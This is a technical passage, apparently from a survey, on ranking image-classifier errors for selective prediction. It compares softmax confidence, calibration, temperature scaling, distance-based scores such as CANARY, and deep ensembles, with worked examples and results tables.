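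The accepted error rate is also uncertain. Classifier A's rate of 2.5% was measured on 800 accepted predictions, which gives a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.4% to 3.6%. A builder who has to show that the true rate is below 3% needs more images, even if the error AUROC is already precise enough.

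## Scoring inputs by the classifier's own output

The simplest error predictors use only the logits, which the classifier computes anyway, so they need almost no extra computation. They also work on a classifier that someone else trained. The table below gives the usual ones. In it, zₖ is the logit of class *k* and pₖ is its softmax output. The classes are in descending order of logit, so class 1 is the predicted class and class 2 is the runner-up. In every row, a higher value means more confidence. The logits (2, 1, 0) are from the earlier example, for "cat", "fox" and "dog".

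| Score | Formula | Logits (2, 1, 0) | Logits (5, 4, 3) | Logits (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | p₁ | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.333 |
| Negative entropy | Σ pₖ ln pₖ | −0.832 | −0.832 | −1.099 |
| Softmax margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0 |
| Logit margin | z₁ − z₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum logit | z₁ | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Negative energy | ln Σ exp(zₖ) | 2.408 | 5.408 | 3.099 |
| DOCTOR | Σ pₖ² | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.333 |

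The MSP has the most direct interpretation, because it is the probability that the predicted label is right if the softmax outputs equal the true class probabilities. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and ln *K* when *K* classes share it equally. The two margins measure how far the second-ranked class is behind the first, and therefore how close the classifier is to returning a different label.

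The maximum logit and energy reflect the overall level of the logits, which the softmax function discards. Adding 3 to every logit raises both scores by 3 but leaves the softmax outputs unchanged. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), a paper on classifiers that return a set of labels instead of one, argues for using this information. An easy image and a hard one can both have an MSP near 1 and an entropy near zero, but energy still separates them when the easy image has larger logits overall.

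There is a reason to doubt that this helps with finding errors. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax output for the true class. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change this loss, so nothing in it ties the overall level of the logits to being right. Energy also has an odd property, which follows from the definition of softmax:

negative energy = z₁ − ln p₁

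When two inputs have the same top logit, the one with the lower MSP therefore gets the higher energy-based confidence. In the table, the three-way tie scores 3.099, while the prediction with one clearly highest logit scores 2.408.

In *DOCTOR*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) proposed summing the squares of all the softmax outputs. One minus this sum, *g*, is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the softmax output would differ. They proved that the true probability of error lies between 1 − √g and 1 − g, with both limits widening as the softmax outputs depart from the true class probabilities. For the "cat" prediction, the limits are 0.29 and 0.49 before any widening. If the softmax outputs are exact, the limits don't widen, but one minus the MSP is then the exact probability of error, 0.335.

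With two classes, the MSP, entropy, both margins and DOCTOR rank inputs the same way, because each depends only on p₁ and rises with it. They can disagree only when there are three or more classes.

### Results on unshifted data

Kalita and Singh compared most of these scores on four datasets in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026). They took four CNNs already trained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer for each dataset. The table gives error AUROCs, averaged over the four networks and three runs of each. STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes, Intel-Scene contains landscapes and street views in six classes, and OCTMNIST contains retinal scans in four classes.

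| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Intel-Scene | OCTMNIST | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.876 |
| Logit margin | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.773 | 0.874 |
| Negative entropy | 0.873 | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.782 | 0.870 |
| Maximum logit | 0.813 | 0.910 | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.804 |
| Negative energy | 0.794 | 0.890 | 0.686 | 0.767 | 0.784 |

The MSP, the margin and entropy performed similarly, and the two scores that depend on the overall level of the logits performed much worse. With vision transformers, a newer network design, the margin did slightly better than the MSP, at 0.895 against 0.891.

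Kalita and Singh attribute the weakness of energy to the way they trained the last layers, which left the scale of the logits uncalibrated, but that can't be the whole explanation. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained three networks from start to finish on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the MSP beat both the maximum logit and energy in all six cases, by 2.5 to 8.2 percentage points of error AUROC.

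In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of a ten-class image classifier, the rank correlation between the MSP and entropy on the test images rounded to 1.000. The classifier's most common mistakes were calling a dog a cat (67 images) and a cat a dog (66 images). When two classes hold nearly all the probability, the softmax-based scores behave as they do in a two-class problem, which may be why they agreed so well. The scores can disagree more when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AURC of 0.070 for the MSP and 0.077 for entropy with a CNN, although the two scores tied with a vision transformer.

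These figures cover all predictions, and the ranking is worse among the confident ones. Kalita and Singh separately examined predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, which left about 600 images per run, with 15 errors. On these, the logit margin had an error AUROC of 0.773. Anyone who intends to reject only a few inputs relies on a score to separate confident errors from everything else, and the overall AUROC overstates how well it does that.

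DOCTOR barely improved on the MSP for images. Granese and colleagues reported that, using only the softmax outputs, DOCTOR had error AUROCs of 94.0% on CIFAR-10 and 87.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 93.8% and 86.9% for the MSP. The two methods tied on two other image datasets. The difference was larger on customer reviews of fashion products, where DOCTOR scored 89.7% and the MSP 87.4%.

That larger lead is probably an artefact. The researchers also tested a second version of DOCTOR, which rejects a prediction when (1 − p₁)/p₁ exceeds a threshold. This is the same as rejecting when the MSP is below a threshold, so the second version and the MSP must have identical error AUROCs. But the published figures are 89.7% for the second version and 87.4% for the MSP on the fashion reviews, and 68.5% and 93.8% on CIFAR-10. The differences must come from how the researchers computed the areas, perhaps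 from testing too few thresholds.

Granese and colleagues got better results by shifting every pixel slightly before scoring the image, in a direction set by the gradient of the score. On CIFAR-10 this raised DOCTOR's error AUROC to 95.2%, and the share of correct predictions rejected when catching 95% of the errors fell from 17.9% to 13.9%. The method requires access to the network's internals and a second run on every image. They also had no validation data and reported settings that worked well on average across the test datasets, so the gain may be smaller on new data.

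### Why the MSP is hard to beat

If the softmax outputs equal the true class probabilities, the probability of error is 1 − p₁, where p₁ is the largest output, and no other score can rank the inputs better. Chow established this rule in his work on rejection, decades before anyone applied it to deep networks.

If softmax outputs are exact, predictions with outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) are each wrong 40% of the time. Entropy (0.67 against 0.95) and DOCTOR rank the first as safer, while the margin (0.2 against 0.4) ranks the second as safer. Only the MSP correctly treats them as equal. The other scores can improve on the MSP only when the softmax outputs are wrong in a systematic way that those scores happen to counteract.

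Softmax outputs are never exact, but minimising the log-loss pushes them towards the true probabilities. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) argue that if a simple transformation of the logits gave better estimates, a classifier trained and tuned to minimise log-loss would probably have learned it already. They add that developers often tune modern classifiers for accuracy instead, which leaves some room to improve the estimates.

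Zhu and colleagues attribute energy's poor results to its purpose, which is to detect inputs from unknown classes. Suppose the inputs are numbers on a line and each of two known classes forms a bell-shaped cluster. Errors on these classes happen between the clusters, where p₁ is low. Inputs from unknown classes can also lie far outside both clusters, where p₁ is close to 1. The best way to detect inputs from unknown classes is to compare how common each input is among the known classes with how common it is among the unknown ones, but this comparison does not identify the region where the known classes overlap.

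### Calibration and expected calibration error

A confidence score is calibrated if predictions made at 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and the same holds for every other score. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* was overconfident. Its mean MSP on 1,000 images was 0.981, while its accuracy was 92.4%.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages these differences with each bin weighted by its size:

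ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

The ten predictions from the previous section have confidences from 0.99 down to 0.55, with errors at 0.88 and 0.62. With four bins of equal width between 0 and 1, seven predictions fall in the top bin, with a mean confidence of 0.920 and an accuracy of 6/7, or 0.857. The other three fall in the next bin, with a mean confidence of 0.637 and an accuracy of 0.667. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.063 + 0.3 × 0.030 = 0.053. With ten bins, the same predictions have an ECE above 0.2, because some bins contain a single prediction and so have an accuracy of either 0 or 1. Two published ECEs are therefore comparable only if they use the same bins and enough data to fill them.

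A classifier can be well calibrated but rank its errors poorly, or the reverse. A classifier with 90% accuracy that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90 has an ECE of zero but an error AUROC of 0.5. If it instead gave every correct prediction 0.60 and every wrong one 0.59, its error AUROC would be 1, although its confidence would be about 30 percentage points too low.

Zhu and colleagues split the expected log-loss into three parts. Calibration loss measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Grouping loss arises when inputs with the same score have different true probabilities, for example when half of the predictions at 0.90 are right 99% of the time and the other half 81%. The third part comes from outcomes that the input does not determine. Removing the calibration loss can leave the grouping loss unchanged or increase it, and when the grouping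 loss is large, the score fails to separate safe predictions from risky ones.

### How rescaling affects the ranking

Many calibration methods convert a classifier's confidence scores into better probabilities without changing the classifier. If the conversion is strictly increasing, the predictions stay in the same order, so error AUROC, AURC and AUGRC don't change, however much the ECE improves.

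Histogram binning is not strictly increasing, because it gives every prediction in a bin the same score, the accuracy measured in that bin. Applied to the ten predictions with the same four bins, it gives the top seven a confidence of 0.857 and the other three 0.667. The ECE on these predictions drops from 0.053 to zero. But the error at rank 6 now ties with six correct predictions, five of which used to rank above it, and the error AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.625. A user who wants to reject one of the top seven now has to choose at random. If a bin has a lower accuracy than the one below it, histogram binning also reverses the order of the predictions in the two bins.

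Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for this reason, citing a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which binning consistently lowered the error AUROC. Elsewhere in the paper, they group histogram binning with methods that preserve the ordering and so leave the selective classification gap unchanged, but only strictly increasing conversions do this.

Temperature scaling, the most common calibration method, divides every logit by the same positive number *T* before the softmax. A *T* above 1 makes the output probabilities more even and a *T* below 1 makes them more extreme, but neither changes the predicted label. Developers normally choose the *T* that gives the lowest log-loss on validation data.

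With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the ranking. The logits below belong to two inputs, A and B.

| Input | Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.965 |
| B | (1.5, 0, −5) | 0.817 | 0.953 |

The MSP equals 1/(1 + R), where *R* is the sum of exp((zₖ − z₁)/T) over all classes except the predicted one. At T = 1, two classes contribute 0.135 each for A, so R is 0.271. For B, one class contributes 0.223 of an R of 0.225. Halving the temperature squares each contribution, which shrinks smaller contributions by a larger factor. R becomes 0.037 for A and 0.050 for B, so A now has the higher MSP. At very low temperatures, only the second-highest logit matters, and the MSP ranks inputs by the logit margin, which is 2 for A and 1.5 for B. With only two classes, R has a single term, so the order is the same at any temperature.

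Temperature scaling can change how the MSP ranks inputs when there are more than two classes, although Kalita and Singh write that it does not. In their own results, it raised the AUROC for detecting errors on STL-10 from 0.950 to 0.951.

### The dispute over whether calibration helps

Zhu and colleagues concluded that popular calibration methods are often useless or harmful for finding errors. Most of the methods they tested change how the classifier is trained, and so which errors it makes. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the classifier already handles well. The results below are for one network on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The AUGRC values are derived from the other two columns and account for the differences in accuracy.

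| Training | Accuracy | Error AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3% | 0.901 | 0.0069 |
| Mixup | 94.7% | 0.862 | 0.0083 |
| Label smoothing | 93.9% | 0.814 | 0.0126 |
| Focal loss | 93.9% | 0.907 | 0.0073 |

Label smoothing harmed the ranking most. Zhu and colleagues found that it lowered the confidence of correct predictions, which made them harder to tell from errors. Focal loss barely changed the ranking here or on CIFAR-100, where it reduced another network's ECE from 8.0% to 1.35% and its error AUROC only from 86.2% to 86.1%. The evidence of serious harm is therefore mainly about training with softened labels and doesn't extend to every method that improves calibration.

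Zhu and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, which does not change which inputs the classifier gets wrong. When they fitted the temperature on validation data, the error AUROC fell in all six combinations of network and dataset, by between 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points. When they fitted it on the test data, the error AUROC rose in all six, by at most 0.24 points.

Galil and colleagues (2023) tested ImageNet classifiers and favoured error AUROC as the measure. Rabanser and Papernot cite this work as evidence that temperature scaling can help. According to Cattelan and Silva, the work found that temperature scaling improved selective classification for some of the models and made it worse for others.

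Rabanser and Papernot measured ECE and E-AURC for their three CIFAR-100 networks, with five runs of each. Temperature scaling consistently reduced the ECE but left the E-AURC almost unchanged.

These findings are compatible. Zhu and colleagues' strongest conclusion was about changes to training, while the other two teams adjusted finished classifiers. The effect of temperature scaling alone was small on networks trained on CIFAR and varied more across the ImageNet classifiers, which came from many developers with different training methods. The measures also differ, since AURC and E-AURC give the most confident errors much more weight than error AUROC does.

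Whether temperature scaling improves or worsens the ranking of errors may depend on whether the classifier starts out overconfident or underconfident. Calibrating an underconfident classifier requires a temperature below 1, which moves the MSP towards the logit margin. Cattelan and Silva found that underconfident classifiers gained most from this kind of adjustment. Calibrating an overconfident classifier requires a temperature above 1, which moves the MSP the other way and gives unlikely classes more influence. This would explain why Zhu and colleagues, whose networks were overconfident, saw the error AUROC fall. A builder can check the effect on a particular classifier by measuring the ranking on validation data before and after scaling.

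### Repairing a poor confidence score

Some accurate classifiers have poor confidence scores. Cattelan and Silva studied 84 published ImageNet classifiers, including EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large and accurate CNN. When they ranked its predictions by MSP, the error rate on accepted predictions never fell below 5%, and at low coverage it rose as they rejected more predictions.

Normalised AURC divides E-AURC by the value that random scores would give, so that classifiers with different accuracies can be compared. It is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one. EfficientNet-V2-XL scored 0.440 with the MSP, 0.768 with the maximum logit and 0.194 with the logit margin. On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, the MSP scored 0.184 and no other method tested gave a noticeable improvement.

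One repair is to choose the temperature that gives the lowest AURC on held-out images instead of the lowest log-loss. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, this reduced the normalised AURC to 0.196, compared with 0.351 when they chose the temperature in the usual way. The best repair for this network dropped the softmax function. It subtracts the mean logit *m* from every logit, divides by a measure of their overall size, and takes the largest result:

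score = (z₁ − m) / (Σ |zₖ − m|^q)^(1/q)

The exponent *q* is chosen using the held-out images. For the logits (2, 1, 0) and *q* = 2, the mean is 1 and the size after subtracting it is √2, so the score is (2 − 1)/√2 ≈ 0.71. The logits (4, 2, 0) have the same score, because dividing by the size removes differences in scale between inputs. With a large *q*, the many small logits hardly affect the size. This helps if a classifier gives too much probability to classes that are almost certainly wrong, which is a form of underconfidence.

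With this score, the normalised AURC of EfficientNet-V2-XL fell to 0.169, and the user who wanted a 2% error rate could get it at 55% coverage. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 gained considerably from adjustments like these. Cattelan and Silva recommend keeping the MSP for the other 26, so their method has the user return to it if the new score is no better on the held-out images. This makes harm unlikely, but it also raises their average gains, because every loss counts as zero. The average gain in normalised AURC was 0.037 for ordinary temperature scaling, 0.058 for a temperature chosen by AURC and 0.069 for the new score.

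On ImageNet, the repair achieved nearly its full benefit with fewer than 500 labelled images, which is less than one for every two classes. After the repair, the 84 classifiers ranked almost the same by AURC as by accuracy. Someone choosing among published models could therefore pick the most accurate one and then repair its confidence scores, instead of accepting lower accuracy to get better scores.

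Cattelan and Silva did not establish why so many classifiers are underconfident, but they suspect label smoothing and mixup, both common in modern training. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues support this, since both methods weakened the ranking. A builder who takes over a classifier trained with either method has good reason to test the logit margin and the repaired score as well as the MSP.

### Rounding errors in the MSP

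Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding can stop the MSP from ranking a classifier's most confident predictions. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994. When the top logit leads the others by more than about 17, the MSP is closer to 1 than that and is rounded to exactly 1. All such predictions tie, including any errors among them. This starts at a lead of about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and 37 in 64-bit arithmetic.

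Accurate, highly confident classifiers suffer most. These are the results for a vision transformer with 98.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Arithmetic | Predictions affected by rounding | Error AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3% | 0.00761 |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9% | 0.00348 |
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9% | 0.00095 |

The classifier and its labels are the same in all three rows. A less confident CNN on the same dataset had an error AUROC of 93.7% in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

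32-bit arithmetic is the default, so this fault can distort comparisons between methods. On BREEDS, a dataset built from ImageNet, the vision transformer's MSP had an AURC of 0.0046 in 32-bit and 0.0019 in 64-bit. The AURC of the maximum logit, which doesn't go through softmax and so never rounds to 1, was 0.0035. A researcher working in 32-bit would have concluded that the maximum logit was the better score.

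The remedy is to convert the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying the softmax function. Converting the MSP afterwards is too late, because the differences are already gone. Jaeger and colleagues also suggest dividing the logits by a temperature first, but this can change the ranking when there are three or more classes. Another way is to skip the probability and compute its log-odds directly from the logits:

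ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) = z₁ − ln(Σ exp(zₖ) over all classes except the predicted one)

This score strictly increases with the exact MSP, so it ranks inputs as the MSP would without rounding. For the logits (2, 1, 0) it is 0.69, and it keeps growing as the largest logit's lead widens, even after the computed MSP has rounded to 1. Anyone who saves a classifier's outputs for later analysis should save the logits, in at least 32-bit precision, and not just the softmax outputs.

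## Scoring inputs by internal features and repeated predictions

The logits contain more information than the MSP, and the features used to compute them can contain even more. ResNet-18, a common CNN, computes 512 features for each image. If there are ten classes, its last layer turns these features into ten logits, each a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Changing the features without changing any of these sums does not affect scores computed from the logits. For example, a photograph of a cat and a cartoon of a fox could have the same logits even if only the photograph's features resemble those of the training images.

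When a classifier has more classes than features, its logits can preserve all the information in the features, but a single score can't. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, give the example of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes. For any given image, the MSP is sensitive to small feature changes along only one direction, and small changes in the 767 directions perpendicular to it have almost no effect.

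The same is true of any smooth score that consists of one number, not just the MSP. This shows where extra information could be, but only experiments can show whether that information helps find errors. Researchers have looked for it by comparing an input's features with those of training examples and by making several predictions for the same input.

### Three distances

Trust Score, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares an input's distance from its predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. The method first discards training examples in sparsely populated regions of each class, because they may be mislabelled or unusual. For a new input, it then finds the distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class and to the nearest remaining example of any other class. The score is the second distance divided by the first. Distances of 4 and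 6 give a score of 1.5, while distances of 4 and 2 give 0.5 because the input is closer to a class that the classifier did not choose.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the average of a class, taking into account how much each feature normally varies:

d² = (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)

Here φ is the input's feature vector, μ is the average feature vector of the class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 3 units from the average on the first feature has a distance of 3, while an input 10 units away on the second has a distance of only 1, because differences of that size are common for that feature. The usual method computes an average for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, measures the input's distance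 to every class average, and keeps the smallest. *ShiftGuard* used the distance to the predicted class's average, calculated with a simpler formula that ignores correlations between features.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class. The method stores the features of the training examples, measures the distance from the new input's features to each of them, and uses the *k*-th smallest distance as the score. With *k* above 1, a single stray training example can't give an unusual input a low score. The standard version searches the examples of all classes, regardless of the predicted label.

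Shin and Kim tested all three on ImageNet classifiers. The table shows error AUROCs averaged over 77 sets of corrupted or otherwise shifted images.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

The MSP was best on every network. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing, which means wrong predictions tended to look more typical than correct ones.

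### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Researchers developed the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores to detect inputs unlike the training data, but many errors happen on inputs that closely resemble it. The handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 has many close neighbours in the training set, some labelled 4 and some labelled 9, so its nearest-neighbour distance is small. Trust Score works better on this digit because it compares two distances. Both are small and their ratio is close to 1, so the digit gets a low score. This may be why Trust Score did best of the three in the table.

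A distance score can also reject a correct prediction. For example, a dog photographed from an odd angle may be far from every training example and still be easy to recognise.

*Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) tested a score outside image classification, on flow cytometry data, which measure the properties of individual cells. The score was based on how much each subject's data differed from the training set. It worked well in a test group measured with a different panel of markers, where the median threshold kept about 60% of the correctly classified subjects and only about 20% of the misclassified ones. In another group, measured at a different time, the score hardly separated the two, and higher thresholds kept slightly more of the misclassified subjects than of the correctly classified ones. Classification accuracy was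 79% in the first group and 84% in the second.

A distance score partly duplicates the MSP, because an input close to the centre of its predicted class usually has a large logit for that class. Shin and Kim tested how much of the information was new by varying the design of a distance score. Comparing an input with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the error AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with the MSP. A score that works well alone may therefore add almost nothing to the MSP, so the useful test of a second score is how much the combination improves on the MSP.

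### How CANARY combines distance with the MSP

Shin and Kim designed CANARY to measure what the MSP leaves out. It works on a trained classifier and uses the features from just before the last layer.

1. **Remove the main directions of variation.** CANARY takes the training images that the classifier labels correctly and subtracts their average features. It then uses principal component analysis to find the 512 directions in which the features vary most, and removes them. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 of the 768 dimensions. Shin and Kim expect the removed directions to contain most of the differences between classes, which the last layer already uses.
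2. **Measure distance to the predicted class.** In the remaining dimensions, CANARY finds the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. **Convert both scores to percentiles.** The distance percentile, *sᵣ*, is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. The MSP percentile, *sₘ*, is the share of those images with an MSP no higher than the new image's. High values of both suggest a correct prediction.
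4. **Combine the percentiles.** The final score is a weighted sum of their logarithms:

S = w ln sₘ + (1 − w) ln sᵣ

Shin and Kim chose the weight *w* on clean validation images. They randomly split the images in half five times, each time finding the weight with the highest error AUROC on one half and testing it on the other, and averaged the results. They used the same weight for all shifted images. It was 0.95 for networks with a good MSP and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, where the MSP was weaker.

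Two example images show how the weight affects the ranking. Image A has an MSP percentile of 0.30 and a distance percentile of 0.60. Image B has percentiles of 0.32 and 0.05. The MSP alone ranks B slightly higher. At a weight of 0.95, A scores −1.17 and B scores −1.23, so the order reverses. At that weight, this difference in distance can reverse the order only if B's MSP percentile is no more than about 14% higher than A's. At a weight of 0.70, it could do so even if B's MSP percentile were nearly three times A's.

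As printed, the formula can't rank very unusual images against each other. If an image is further away than every correctly classified validation image, its distance percentile is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. All such images would tie for last place, whatever their MSP. Setting a small minimum percentile avoids this.

A nearest-neighbour distance suits this task because the remaining features have different distributions in different networks. In ViT-B/16, they roughly follow a bell curve within each class. In the CNNs and in Swin-B, another transformer, extreme values are much more common, so methods that assume a bell curve describe the features poorly. The nearest-neighbour estimate was close to the best option in both cases.

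### How much CANARY helps

In their main test, Shin and Kim ran five ImageNet classification networks on 77 sets of shifted images, for a total of 385 combinations of network and shift. Seventy-five of the sets came from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five severities. The other two were ImageNet-A, which contains unmodified photographs that classifiers often mislabel, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The table gives averages over the 77 sets for the three networks reported in detail.

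| Network | Score | Error AUROC | E-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | MSP | 0.8537 | 0.0582 | 0.0982 |
| ViT-B/16 | CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.0578 | 0.0980 |
| ConvNeXt-B | MSP | 0.8531 | 0.0614 | 0.0961 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CANARY | 0.8576 | 0.0569 | 0.0951 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | MSP | 0.8318 | 0.0875 | 0.1553 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | CANARY | 0.8406 | 0.0780 | 0.1533 |

These gains are small. Out of 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction from ViT-B/16, the MSP puts 8,537 in the right order and CANARY puts 8,545. On EfficientNet-B4, CANARY orders 88 more pairs correctly than the MSP, about 5% of those the MSP gets wrong. The size of the gain also depends on the measure. E-AURC falls by 11% on EfficientNet-B4, but AUGRC falls by only 1.3%. This drop in AUGRC means that a user would accept two fewer errors per 1,000 images, averaged over all coverages.

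The better argument for CANARY is that it rarely does worse than the MSP. It matched or beat the MSP in 382 of the 385 combinations on E-AURC and in 379 on error AUROC, and its largest loss was 0.0002. Trust Score matched or beat the MSP on error AUROC in only 17 combinations and was as much as 0.133 lower.

The 385 results are not fully independent, because ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation images, so most of the tests for a network use the same photographs. Shin and Kim also used the clean versions of those photographs to set the percentiles and the weight. A single weight leaves little room for overfitting, but ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet (a separately collected set of photographs of everyday objects) are stronger tests. The gains were largest on these three.

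Gains also tended to be larger when the MSP was weaker on clean images. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their fine-tuning. On clean images, the MSP had error AUROCs of 0.878 for the first and 0.865 for the second. Under shift, CANARY's gain was 0.08 percentage points for the first and 0.42 for the second. Network design can't explain this difference, but fine-tuning also changes the features, so the comparison doesn't prove that the quality of the MSP caused it.

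There may be simpler ways to fix a weak MSP. Shin and Kim compared CANARY with 19 scores, but not with the logit margin or the normalised logit score, which Cattelan and Silva used to fix EfficientNet-V2-XL's confidence estimates. Both need only the logits, so they are worth trying first on a similar network, before checking whether CANARY adds anything.

On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, CANARY raised the mean error AUROC from 0.792 to 0.796, while fDBD, a score based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, reached 0.801. But fDBD was less dependable on the ImageNet networks, where it scored as much as 0.066 below the MSP.

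The extra computation is minor. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the stored training features take up about 0.6 GB, and scoring one image takes about 50 microseconds on a desktop graphics card.

CANARY cannot detect an error if the image looks typical of the wrong class. Suppose a classifier labels a husky as a wolf, and the husky's features match those of correctly classified wolves. The prediction's MSP is high and the image's distance to the wolf class is small, so CANARY ranks the prediction as safe. Shin and Kim suggest that finding such errors would require other information, such as information from the raw image.

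### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. The ensemble averages the networks' softmax outputs for an image, predicts the class with the highest average, and uses that average as its MSP. The table shows the probability that each of three hypothetical networks assigns to "cat" for two images, when the only other class is "dog".

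| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Network 1 is more confident about image B than image A, but the ensemble is more confident about A. If image B shows a dog, averaging has moved a confident error down the confidence ranking. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes this as suppressing errors peculiar to one network, which may lower AURC. Averaging also pulls confidence away from the extremes, which may worsen calibration.

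Averaging can't help when all the networks make the same mistake with high confidence. Shared errors are common, as Meding's "impossible" images showed.

In 2025, Rabanser and Papernot compared the MSP, temperature scaling, ensembles of five networks, and self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training. On CIFAR-100, the ensembles reduced E-AURC the most, while self-adaptive training reduced it slightly. They attribute the ensembles' gain to better ordering of predictions. Some of the gain may instead come from higher accuracy, because averaging usually reduces errors and E-AURC depends on accuracy even when the ranking is no better. Reporting each ensemble's accuracy and error AUROC would separate the two effects.

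An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of the language model Gemma 3 4B again ranked errors better than a single copy, this time on multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling, by contrast, mainly improved calibration.

### Disagreement is a weaker signal than average confidence

An ensemble also shows how much its members disagree. Predictive variance measures this as the spread of their probabilities. Mutual information measures it as the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs. Mutual information is zero when all members give the same probabilities and rises as they diverge.

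Disagreement between networks can miss an obvious risk. If two networks both give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 for an image, their mutual information is zero, the safest possible score, even though the two labels are equally likely. If one network gives "cat" 0.9 for a second image and the other gives it 0.6, the mutual information is about 0.06, so a user relying on this measure would reject the second prediction first. The average MSP is 0.50 for the first image and 0.75 for the second, so a user relying on MSP would reject the first prediction first, which is more sensible.

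This happened in practice in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026). The study scored the same ensemble predictions in three ways:

| Score | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP of the average | 0.0310 | 0.0230 |
| Predictive variance | 0.0362 | 0.0262 |
| Mutual information | 0.0450 | 0.0304 |

The researchers had chosen mutual information as their main score in advance because it measures disagreement between predictions. A paired bootstrap confirmed that it ranked errors worse than either of the other two scores. The labels were the same for all three scores, so differences in accuracy can't explain the result. Someone who has trained an ensemble should start with the MSP of the average output.

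### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one of its members, so it should be compared with a single larger network that uses the same amount of computation. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues questioned whether ensembles estimate uncertainty better than a single network of similar accuracy, and found limits to the claimed advantages. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) compared ensembles with larger single networks by how much computation they used. It found that ensembles made better use of large amounts of computation and gave more reliable improvements on data unlike the training set.

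The 2023 paper also describes a way to reduce the computation an ensemble needs. A user with a fixed threshold only needs to know whether each input's score is above or below it. The system runs one network on every input, and runs the others only when the first score falls within a window around the threshold. If a fifth of the inputs to a five-network ensemble fall in the window, the average input needs 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 network runs instead of 5. However, the first network's most confident errors fall outside the window, so the other networks don't run on those inputs and can't correct them.

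The networks can also differ in size. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) pairs a large network with a smaller "sidekick" that needs less computation. At every level of computation tested, these pairs let the user accept significantly more predictions at a fixed accuracy. They also raised accuracy over the full test set, so their lower AURC reflects a better classifier as well as better confidence scores.

### Monte Carlo dropout

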